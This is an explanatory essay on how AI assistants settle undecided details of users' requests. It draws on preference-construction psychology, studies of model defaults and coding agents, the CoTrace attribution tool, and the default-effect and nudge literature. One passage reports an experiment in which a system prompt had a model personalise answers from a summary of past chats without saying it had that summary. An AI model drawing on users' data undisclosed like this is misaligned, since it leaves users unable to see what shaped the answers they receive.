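# How AI assistants shape users' half-formed intentions

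## What a half-formed intention is

A half-formed intention is an aim with a clear direction and some undecided details. People often ask an AI assistant for something before they have settled exactly what they want. A man who types "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" knows he wants a toast, but he may not have decided how long or how funny it should be, or which story about his sister it should tell.

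Half-formed intentions are normal. The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as partial, meaning that people commit to an end and fill in the plan as they go. Most people who agree to give a toast in June, for example, have not yet thought of any of the words. An assistant can fill in the rest for them. It returns a complete toast in a few seconds, with a length, a tone and a story that the user may not have chosen. If the user likes it well enough to read it at the wedding, the assistant has settled part of what they wanted to say. This hardly matters for one toast, but across very many users it could make people's speeches, essays and plans more alike, and it gives whoever builds the assistant a way to influence what people end up wanting.

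### Why a detail is missing

The toast request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out details that the answer depends on, and you can't tell from its wording why they are missing. Suppose the couple have asked every speaker to keep to three minutes. The brother has decided the length but didn't type it. He has not thought about the tone, but if anyone asked "funny or sentimental?" he would immediately say "funny". He has a dozen memories of his sister but no idea which of them belongs in a toast, and if asked, he would say "I don't know, what do you think?"

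Only the length of the toast had a right answer before the assistant wrote anything, so a five-minute toast is a mistake, and the brother is pointing out an error when he complains. The assistant could have got the length right by asking, by seeing the limit in an earlier message, or by a lucky guess.

The brother had not chosen a tone before he was asked, though this case looks similar because one question settles it. He decides when asked, based on tastes he already has, and the wording of the question has some influence on his answer, since "solemn" was not one of the options. An assistant that writes a funny toast without asking has correctly predicted his decision, which is a little different from discovering one he had already made.

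A user's intent is indeterminate when they have no view on a detail, so there is no decision for the assistant to predict or discover. For example, an assistant drafts a toast for a man to give about his older sister, and the draft says that she taught him to ride a bicycle. Something like that did happen. He reads the draft, remembers the street and the scraped knee, and by evening he wants to tell that story. He had no intention on this point until he read the draft. He might have been just as pleased with a draft about a long car journey, and then he would have wanted that story instead. Asking him whether the toast is what he wanted is therefore an unreliable way to check the assistant's work, because what he wants now came partly from the toast.

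A person can have no view on something and still care about it. The brother doesn't care whether the toast opens with "Good evening" or "Hello, everyone". He does care which story he tells, and would immediately reject one about his sister's ex-boyfriend, but he can't say in advance which one he would keep.

### Do people find their preferences or make them?

Since around 1970, psychologists have doubted that preferences are facts stored in the head. Many hold that people often have constructed preferences, which they form while answering or choosing rather than retrieve from memory. On this view, someone can care about a choice and still have no preference to report.

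The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic produced in the laboratory (*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, 1971). They later repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of the field, gives a typical pair of bets from the casino experiment, in which each chip was worth 25 cents. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. A sensible person could reasonably choose either, since both bets are worth 9 chips on average ((11 × 12 − 24) / 12 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12).

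Each gambler first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which he would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but the long shot got the higher price about 88% of the time. Among the gamblers who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still put a higher price on the long shot.

That is a real inconsistency, and an experimenter can use it to take someone's money. A gambler might prefer a safer bet to a long shot, yet price the safer bet at 10 chips and the long shot at 14. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 14 chips, lets him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for 10. He has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and she can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with some of their more persistent subjects.

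Their explanation is that the two questions set off different ways of thinking. A person naming a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts downward, usually not far enough, so the 79 chips have the most influence on the price. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight. People may not notice the inconsistency. Lichtenstein recorded an interview with one student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times but bid more for the other each time (500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 each time for the safer bet). He answered "Yeah" when asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

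This result troubled economists because their theories assume that a person's ranking of two options stays the same however the question is asked. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments with the stated aim of discrediting the result for economics. They listed thirteen objections, including that the original experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly, but the reversals still appeared in their experiments.

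Neither answer has a better claim to be the gambler's real preference, and Slovic concludes that in such cases there is no "master list" from which people read their preferences. He limits this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) extends the argument to shopping, arguing that because people have limited capacity for working things out, they often lack well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) draws the same lesson from a 1991 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, and bases CoPref, its model of users who learn what they want, on this literature.

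After failing to get rid of the reversals, Plott offered a different defence in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable, coherent preferences but have to learn what they are through "reflection and practice". On this view, early choices are full of error, and later ones, made with experience and something at stake, show what the person wanted all along. In the toast example, the brother would already have a preferred story and would need a few drafts to find out which one it is.

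Some evidence supports Plott. Slovic himself reports that economists eventually made reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that people rarely face penalties for inconsistency within minutes. In their repeated markets without such penalties, the gap between what people will pay for a thing and what they will sell it for shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not.

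Even when people's choices become stable, it is hard to tell whether they reflect preferences those people already had. Tufano (2008) tested this in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* by asking 200 students how much money they would need to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. The students answered in 32 separate groups over six rounds, and each group's middle price was announced after every round. If the students were discovering their own tolerance for vinegar, randomly formed groups should have ended up at about the same average. The groups were statistically indistinguishable in round one, but by round six they had drifted apart, while prices within each group had moved closer together. The group a student sat in accounted for 17% of the variation in prices at the start and 57% at the end. So a student could reach a steady price and feel sure of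 it, even though it was largely the group's price. Tufano cites another experiment that found no such drift. Hardly anyone has a settled price for drinking vinegar, but that makes the experiment more relevant here, because hardly anyone has a settled view on wedding anecdotes either.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took a position in between. He had objected to Plott that the hypothesis assumes a hidden rationality whenever people's behaviour fails to display any. But in emails published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), he also held that people who give two conflicting answers can often say which one is closer to their "true self". For example, they wish they saved more or ate fewer sweets. In other cases, he thought, they are dumbfounded, and there is no truer answer to appeal to. Sugden suspects that people's judgements about their true selves also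 shift with context.

Plott's view, then, looks strongest for things a person has done many times with clear results. The brother knows that he loses his composure if he speaks for more than a few minutes, and that he doesn't tell crude jokes in front of his grandmother. These preferences are stable but unspoken, and an assistant that overrides them makes a mistake. The constructive view fits choices that are new, arise only once, and involve considerations with no common measure, such as which story to tell at a sister's wedding. The disagreement also matters less here than it might seem. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, assume that true preferences exist, and still conclude that people are less likely to learn their tastes for rare things and may settle on something else. The brother may have a true favourite among his dozen memories, but he won't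 give this toast often enough to find out.

### What designers take for granted

People who build AI systems have to make some assumption about what users intend, if only by default. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of user intent from 198 papers describing systems that write, code or design together with a user. The papers appeared in eleven human-computer interaction conferences and journals from 2016 onward. Because a paper can't show what a user had in mind, the researchers classified what each design assumes about the user's aim.

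One of their six headings concerns gaps, and its values roughly match the toast cases. A detail is *underexpressed* if the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, like the three-minute limit. It is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would do, like the greeting. It is *indeterminate* if the user would accept some options and reject others but decides which only after seeing them, like the story. The funny-or-sentimental question has no heading of its own and would probably also count as indeterminate, since the brother makes up his mind during the exchange.

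The strongest pattern Ram and colleagues found is translation, in which the user states an outcome and the system converts it into parameters, structure or constraints that a machine can act on. They conclude that designers usually focus on how to express an outcome, not on whether the user has formed one. They also report that underconstrained and indeterminate gaps make up a large part of the collection, so designers do expect users to leave some things undecided. But most designers take the aim itself as given and treat what is undecided as work to finish on the way to it. Almost none of the systems separate a tentative wish from a firm one, so most would give "Maybe something funny?" and "no more than three minutes" the same weight.

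These are research prototypes, and commercial assistants may differ. *Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "Fantasia" interaction when an assistant completes a task before the user has worked out the aim. The paper also describes a similar habit among machine learning researchers, who tend to treat intent as hidden but stable. Researchers who study human judgement had the habit long before. *Knowing What You Want*, a chapter that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, describes an "article of faith" that people hold well-defined values and that careful questions merely translate them.

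### Interpretive authority

If some details of a request have no prior answer, somebody has to supply one. Interpretive authority is the power to decide what an unfinished request is taken to mean. In the toast example, the assistant exercises it by writing about the bicycle and not the car journey. The people who trained the assistant and designed its interface exercise it too, because they shape which sorts of stories it tends to produce and whether it asks before it writes.

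This power varies with the detail. It is weak over the length, because the brother has his own answer and can check the draft against it. It is stronger over the story, because he can only reject what the assistant shows him. If the assistant offers several stories instead of one, he has more to reject, but the assistant still chooses the list. Ram and colleagues write of systems that work this way: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." They also note that a system can shape what the user wants without visibly taking the initiative, by silently filling in a default.

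This can happen without anyone trying to persuade. Slovic quotes a passage in which he, Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein compared people who design surveys about the value of wetlands or clean air to architects, not archaeologists, because respondents build their answers during the survey. An assistant given a half-formed request is in much the same position. The user can regain some control by saying more. A few words are enough to settle the length and tone, but not the story, because he has nothing to say about it yet.

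## How an assistant fills in what the user left out

When a user types "Write a toast for my sister's wedding," the model usually receives much more than those seven words. The company running the assistant puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and the product may add notes from earlier conversations or the contents of the user's files. The model then writes the toast one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how likely every possible next piece is, given everything so far, and adds one of the likelier ones.

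The early words of the toast settle its tone, even if the model never works out what the brother meant. A toast that opens "Anyone who has been in a car with my sister knows what fear is" is going to be funny, because a joke in the first line makes more jokes likely.

### A weighted mix of readings

One way to describe the outcome is as a mixture over readings, where a reading is one way of taking the request:

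p(answer | request) = Σᵢ p(i | request) × p(answer | i, request)

Here p(i | request) is the weight given to reading i of the request, and p(answer | i, request) is the chance of a particular answer if the request is read that way. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over all readings gives the overall chance of that answer.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for an affectionate toast with a few jokes, 0.3 for a sentimental one and 0.2 for a mostly comic one. The story about the sister teaching her brother to ride a bicycle appears in 40% of the affectionate toasts, 50% of the sentimental ones and 10% of the comic ones, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37. If the brother adds the word "funny", the weights might move to 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The chance of the bicycle story then drops to 0.13, about a third of what it was, even though he said nothing about stories.

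The equation only describes the answers. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same formula and note that any set of probabilities fits it, since any request can be treated as having a single reading. So the fit is no evidence that a model lists readings and weighs them. It may list none, and it may give no weight to a reading that a person would think of at once. For this reason, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes that ambiguity depends partly on the model. Given the same ambiguous question, larger and more capable models tended to produce more of its valid answers.

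Even when a model can recognise several readings of a request, it usually answers based on one without mentioning the others. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call this implicitly committing to one interpretation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but rarely asked a clarifying question unprompted.

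### Where the weights come from

Developers first set a model's weights by training it on a huge body of text. Wedding toasts in that text presumably have a typical length and tone, and the model will tend toward both. Developers then instruction-tune the model on example requests paired with good responses. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) followed two families of models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, through these stages and found that their answers to open-ended questions had already converged strongly after instruction tuning. Enforcing an answer format alone brought out the same tendency in models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, so tuning seems to reveal and amplify a sameness already latent in the original model.

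An interpretive default (the reading or detail an assistant supplies when the user has not) is not always the most common one in the training text. When current models write stories with little direction, they often include a lighthouse keeper called Elias, although the name is uncommon in literature and on the web. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traced this habit in OLMo 3 to the later stages of its training. Only about 3,053 (3.8%) of the 78,958 stories used in those stages contained any of eleven telltale words, but those stories had a disproportionate influence on the model's writing.

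The rest of the weighting happens when the request arrives. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised assistants, the system prompt instructed the model to tailor its responses using a summary of the user's past conversations, without directly stating that it had access to the summary. *OP-Bench* (2026) measured attention, roughly how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, and found that stored memories got more than twice as much as the user's question. The systems fetched memories even when they were irrelevant, and answers written with memory were more alike than answers written without it. If the brother asked about bicycle tyres in April, that could be why his sister is teaching him to ride a bicycle in the June toast, and he couldn't easily tell.

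### Why one reading tends to win

If a model simply drew from the invented weights above, one brother in five would get a comic toast. Training tends to make the split far more lopsided. After instruction tuning, developers often train the model to write answers that score well on a measure learned from people's comparisons of answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where the model started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for the ideal outcome of this training:

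new weight ∝ old weight × exp(β × score)

The number β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. The formula is for whole answers, but it also applies to readings if every toast on a given reading gets the same score. The scores below are invented, like the weights.

| Reading | Score | Old weight | New weight, β = 20 | New weight, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate, a few jokes | 0.80 | 50% | 78% | 99.6% |
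| Sentimental | 0.75 | 30% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Mostly comic | 0.70 | 20% | 4% | 0.002% |

The scores are so close that someone rating these toasts might hardly notice the difference. But the formula turns differences in score into multiples of the old weight, so at the higher setting only about one toast in 55,000 is mostly comic. The brother would have said "funny" if asked, but he will almost certainly not get a funny toast unless he says so.

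*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people comparing answers tend to favour those an untuned model was already likely to give, even when the answers are equally correct. A conventional toast is therefore more likely before tuning and also gets a slightly better score during it. The same paper warns that tuning does not always narrow the range of answers, and that some models on some tasks vary more than the human writing they are compared with.

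Dierking and colleagues also observed this narrowing during training. They trained copies of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Well before the end of the first pass through the training questions, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of training. The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. In most of those failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the view the prompt described. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left their default preference for the favoured side mostly in place.

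Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training in this experiment one-sided, and they do not present it as typical of commercial assistants. It matters here because a strong default does little harm to a user who can override it with one word. In their example, an assistant suggests a recipe with animal products by default but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Typing "funny" will help the brother only if he thinks to do it and the second ability survives.

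An assistant's default behavior often meets needs the user didn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested what happens when a prompt leaves out something its author needs, such as a summary at the top. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. But when a new version of a model replaced the old one, performance on unstated requirements got worse almost twice as often as performance on stated ones.

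Assistants guess less accurately when several answers are fine and only the user's taste separates them. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) give the example of "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", to which iced tea, water and coffee are all valid responses. Without any information about the user, models picked the preferred option about 50%, 28% and 31% of the time on three sets of such problems. The experiment assumes that each user has a stable preference, so its results are weak evidence about choices like the wedding story. Hyk and Saisubramanian call the model's choice "effectively arbitrary", which is true from the user's side, though the choice can be extremely regular.

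### Coding agents with nothing to go on

The clearest measurements of that regularity come from coding agents, assistants that read, write and run code on their own. Software is useful for studying it because a program can often do its job equally well in two ways, and automatic tests can check that both work.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked agents to add a feature to a small task-management program. They built in six choices that did not affect whether the feature worked, such as whether to send a task's ID as a number or as text, and whether to call a yes/no field "completed" or "is_completed". In one condition, they deleted all the existing code that could have served as an example and ran four agents 15 times on each choice. Two agents used Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and two used OpenAI models (gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol). All 360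 results worked, and in all but one, the agent picked the same option as the others given that choice.

The choice the models shared was always the most direct way of doing the job, such as passing the ID along as the program already stored it. Each alternative added a conversion, a wrapper or a longer name that the task didn't require. This helps explain why rival companies' models agreed, but such similarity between models still affects how alike people's work becomes.

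The researchers then put the six example files back, rewritten so that they all went against the default. The agents now followed the files in 359 of 360 runs (the same figure, by coincidence). So the surrounding files could override a default that had looked almost fixed. However, the instructions in this part of the study asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any of the choices, so the agents were partly doing as they were told.

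When the three files closest to the new feature did something one way and three files for a similar feature elsewhere did it another way, the agents followed the nearby files 347 times out of 360. With the positions reversed, they followed the more distant files only 13 times. Nothing in the files explained why the code was written that way, so an agent couldn't tell a deliberate choice from an accident, which could easily be the previous agent's default. The results suggest that whatever an agent happens to choose in the first file of a new project will guide the later ones, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

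Users can influence these choices, and it helps to state what they want in words. On two of the choices, when every existing file went against what the researchers wanted, two of the agents followed the researchers' preference in none of 60 runs if the request didn't mention it. An example code snippet raised this to 38 of 60, and a sentence stating the rule and its priority over existing code raised it to 59. In a separate test, putting the rule in a standing instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of every session, raised the score from 0 to 60 out of 60. Standing instructions therefore also influence what the assistant fills in, and a user may forget having written them.

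All of these findings come from one kind of small web program, except for checks in four real projects that covered two of the choices. In those projects, too, the choice matched nearby code, every time for error handling and 85% of the time for how a program packages its replies.

A weaker source, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, February 2026), covers bigger decisions. It reports 2,430 responses from Anthropic's coding agent to open-ended prompts that never named a product, such as "i need a database, what should i use". The study used version 2.1.39 of Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), all since superseded, on four newly started projects. In several categories one product got nearly all the picks, including GitHub Actions with 94% for automated testing and release and Stripe with 91% for payments. When Ong and Vikati ran an identical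 prompt three times, all three runs agreed 73% of the time.

Ong and Vikati used Claude Code itself to identify what each response recommended, and found a clear main pick in 85% of them. They acknowledge they can't tell whether a product is picked because it is better or because it appears more often in the training text. They also say the three models share a favourite in 18 of 20 categories when like is compared with like, but this overstates the agreement. Their own figures show that for database libraries in JavaScript projects, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 picked its rival Drizzle every time. A developer who typed the same words to both models would usually have got a different product. In 136 of the 2,430 responses, about 6%, the agent asked a clarifying question and made no clear pick.

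Agents also have the most freedom in new projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to established public projects. The changes used 3,988 different outside libraries, but only 1.3% of them added a library the project did not already list. In most real work of this kind, then, the libraries were chosen before the agent started.

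### Who supplied the details

A single request and response shows what the assistant supplies, but in a longer exchange the user reacts to each draft, and it can be hard to tell who decided what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for working this out from a transcript.

CoTrace breaks a goal into an outcome ("a wedding toast") and a list of requirements, each of which a reader could mark as met or not met ("under three minutes"). A language model splits every message in the transcript into single actions and labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. It records which message created, revised or deleted each requirement, then looks for earlier messages that led to it. A message influences a requirement directly if it states or changes it, and indirectly if it only prompts it, as when a five-minute draft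 leads the user to reply "keep it under three". Each link gets a score from 1 to 5, and adding up the scores gives each speaker's share.

CoTrace relies only on what people say. In that example it would probably give the draft some credit for the three-minute limit, even though the brother had decided on the limit before he typed anything. If he reads the bicycle story, likes it and says nothing, CoTrace records no requirement, because it counts only conditions that someone has stated as binding. Its figures for the assistant therefore leave out many defaults that users accept without comment.

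Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations from a public collection covering five companies' chatbots, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier. People were writing, programming, analysing data or planning. The assistants did 96 to 99% of the work of carrying out tasks and 11 to 26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the kind of task. They rarely set the overall aim, but shaped its parts more often and individual requirements most often. In data analysis, they introduced more requirements than the users did.

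Users also took ideas from what the assistant produced, and more of their requirements showed its influence as a conversation went on. One of the researchers reviewed 30 requirements influenced in this way. In 18 of them (60%), the user was responding to material from the assistant, and in 11 of those 18 the material was a draft or other work that the user wanted to refine. The sample is small and only one person judged it, but the pattern matches the wedding example, where reading a draft gives the brother something to have an opinion about.

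Assistants introduced a much larger share of the requirements when users were vague. In simulated conversations, with language models playing the users, that share was 31% under ordinary conditions and 70% when the researchers prompted the simulated users to be unsure of their preferences and give only loose hints. The number of requirements from a session had practically no correlation with the quality of the result.

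One result looks odd beside the coding experiments. Kim and colleagues compared the chats with logs of people working alongside agents that could act on their own, and found that agents supplied a much smaller share of the requirements:

| Task | Chat assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

They conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. Another explanation is that agents say less about the choices they make. In a simulation that kept the tasks and tools the same, assistants that had to send a message before every action introduced 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for those that could act without sending one. The second group mostly wrote to report what they had already done. If an agent passes an ID as a number without mentioning it, the agent has still made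 a choice, but CoTrace can't count it.

The shares also depend on which model is used to trace the requirements. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with over 90% of the labels. But a much smaller model traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, compared with 37% for the main model, GPT-5.2. In some of the mistakes they found, a user gave a broad goal, the assistant turned it into specific requirements, and CoTrace credited the user. Assistants fill in half-formed intentions in this way, so 11 to 26% is more likely to be too low than too high.

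Finally, Kim and colleagues asked ten regular users of AI to plan trips, once with an assistant and once with another person. Afterwards the participants rated on a five-point scale how much they and the assistant had each contributed, then rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves changed the most, falling by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of how far the assistant had shaped the plan changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, for a net drop of 0.4. At least by CoTrace's account, then, they had often misjudged the assistant's part in setting the goal, but had not consistently underrated it.

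The researchers admit that some of that movement may just reflect the numbers on the screen. Still, nine of the ten participants said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". But another thought CoTrace was unfair because it gave users no credit for choosing among the options the assistant had listed.

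## Defaults: why unstated choices tend to stay

The brother who gets a five-minute toast from an assistant could change any part of it by typing a few words, but people like him often change nothing. The default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever option applies unless they change it. Most of the evidence comes from organ donation, pensions and insurance, where someone has to decide what happens to people who don't choose. An assistant's defaults differ in several ways, but this research helps explain why people keep them.

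### Organ donors

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that people construct their answer about becoming an organ donor when asked, so the form of the question influences it. They had tested this online with 161 people. One group imagined moving to a state where nobody was a donor without signing up, and could confirm or change that status. A second group read the same story with donation as the default. A third group had no default and had to choose.

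In the group that had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the group that had to opt out and 79% in the group with no default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point gap. People with no default answered almost the same way as people who started as donors, so nearly all of the gap came from the "not a donor" default.

The gap between real countries was even larger. In four European countries where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% were registered donors. In seven countries that presumed consent, the figure was at least 86%, and in five it was over 99%. But those seven figures count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations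 from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) also finds higher rates under presumed consent, but calls it one factor among many.

Similarly, if the brother reads the toast out unchanged, he didn't object to it, but he may not have agreed with every choice in it.

### Why people leave a default alone

The simplest explanation is that leaving a default takes effort, which can mean finding a form, making a phone call or thinking about one's own death. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. When opting out is that hard, many people who would rather opt out will stay in.

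People may also read a default as a recommendation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concluded that defaults influence people partly because they can reveal what the policymaker thinks. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* later repeated three of the experiments with 602 Americans and confirmed their results. People willing to be donors themselves were more likely to think enrolment should be the default. Other participants, told only which default a policymaker had set, guessed the policymaker's views from it.

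*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, with a preset savings rate and a preset fund. Existing employees then moved their own savings towards that fund, even though the default didn't apply to them, so neither effort nor inertia can explain the move. They did not move towards the preset savings rate. Carroll and colleagues think that people treat a default as advice on subjects they know little about, such as investment funds, but rely on their own judgement about how much they can afford to save.

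The remaining explanation is loss aversion. People tend to judge options as gains or losses from a reference point, and to feel losses more strongly. An employee already enrolled in a pension plan by their company sees leaving as giving up a pension, while one who isn't enrolled sees joining as giving up part of each month's pay. They face the same choice, but each is reluctant to give up what they have.

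*Default pull* (2012) lists inattention separately from these. If leaving a default requires action, people who never notice it will keep it, whatever they would have thought of it.

### How strong the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out and opt-in groups were 0.68 standard deviations apart (d = 0.68), or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no choice. The results varied widely, with 46 showing a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showing no clear effect, and two showing the opposite effect.

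This average compares a default only with the opposite default, so it doesn't measure how far either one moves people from what they would choose with no default. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, that difference was about 3 percentage points for one default and 37 for the other.

To find out why the results varied, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each study's default was likely to work through effort, implied recommendation or a reference point. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry a recommendation or represent the status quo, though the status quo result was weaker in one of their checks. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies made the default much harder to leave, as Chile did, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. Defaults also worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices.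 The researchers suggest this is because people hold weaker preferences about shopping, but they couldn't test it.

The time people take to decide also seems to matter. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found that defaults had more influence on people who decided quickly, and little or none on people who took longer.

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled over 200 studies of nudges, found an average effect of d = 0.43, and called the approach "an effective and widely applicable behavior change tool". *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) calls their meta-analysis the most comprehensive on the subject. Critics have questioned whether the published results on nudges are reliable at all.

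Mertens and colleagues had reported moderate publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and a small study usually finds one only if it overestimates the effect by chance, so the average published effect is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed the same data with a method that averages over different models of this selection, and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion from the data in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

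*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (2024) describes how DellaVigna and Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test such methods for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. The effect at scale was real, but the published average was about six times as large.

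Maier and colleagues' main result combines defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges. Defaults may work better than most of these. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) put the effect of defaults at d = 0.58, about twice its average for all interventions, but that estimate is based on only 14 results, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own collection of studies for publication bias and found that studies with *larger* effects seemed to be missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

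The pension evidence is harder to dismiss because payroll records cover a company's whole workforce, which leaves little room for sampling error. According to Carroll and colleagues, enrolling new employees automatically can raise participation by more than fifty percentage points, and it typically takes over two years for half of the employees to leave a default savings rate of 2% or 3%. Some defaults clearly have large effects, but an average across many kinds of default is a poor guide to any particular one. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, which is hard to apply to someone who doesn't yet know what they want.

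### Where to set a default, and when not to

Somebody has to decide what happens when people say nothing, so economists have asked which default is best. The alternative to a default is active choice, which requires people to choose.

Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had used active choice by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan, and only about 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to telephone enrolment because it was more convenient, and anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

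Three months after joining the company, 69% of the employees who had been made to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired under the new system, who took 30 months to reach 69%. By 42 months the gap had shrunk to 5 points, so most of the extra early members would have joined eventually. The company made the plan more attractive when it changed the system, which should have raised enrollment among the later hires, so the true effect of active choice may be larger.

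Their theory begins with an employee whose best savings rate is *s* and a company that sets the default at *d*. Each month she stays on the default, she loses

L = κ(s − d)²

where κ is a constant. Being twice as far from her best rate therefore costs her four times as much. Leaving the default also has a cost, which is higher in a busy month than in a quiet one, so she may do well to wait. She acts once the cost falls below some cutoff. Her expected total loss works out as

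total loss = average cost of acting, when she does act + L × expected number of months she waits

The cutoff depends on how much she procrastinates, which the model represents with a number β. She multiplies all future costs by β when comparing them with effort today. At β = 1 she weighs the two equally, and at β = 0.5 she counts next month's losses at half their value.

Suppose the cost of acting varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the wrong savings rate costs her 0.1 a month. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following results:

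| Situation | Acts when the cost is below | Average wait | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no procrastination (β = 1) | 0.95 | 1.2 months | 0.85 |
| Default, strong procrastination (β = 0.5) | 0.64 | 6.1 months | 1.18 |
| Must choose immediately | – | none | 1.00 |

The first employee benefits from having a default, because she can wait for a quiet month and doesn't wait too long. The second would be better off if the company made her choose. She might even be better off with a much worse default, since a bigger monthly loss would push her to act.

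A company can't set a different rule for each employee, so the best policy depends on the whole workforce. If employees want similar savings rates and procrastinate little, a default near the middle serves them best. If they want very different rates and procrastinate only moderately, the best default is away from the middle, where it suits some employees well and the rest opt out quickly. If they procrastinate badly, it is best to require them to choose a rate, even when they want fairly similar ones.

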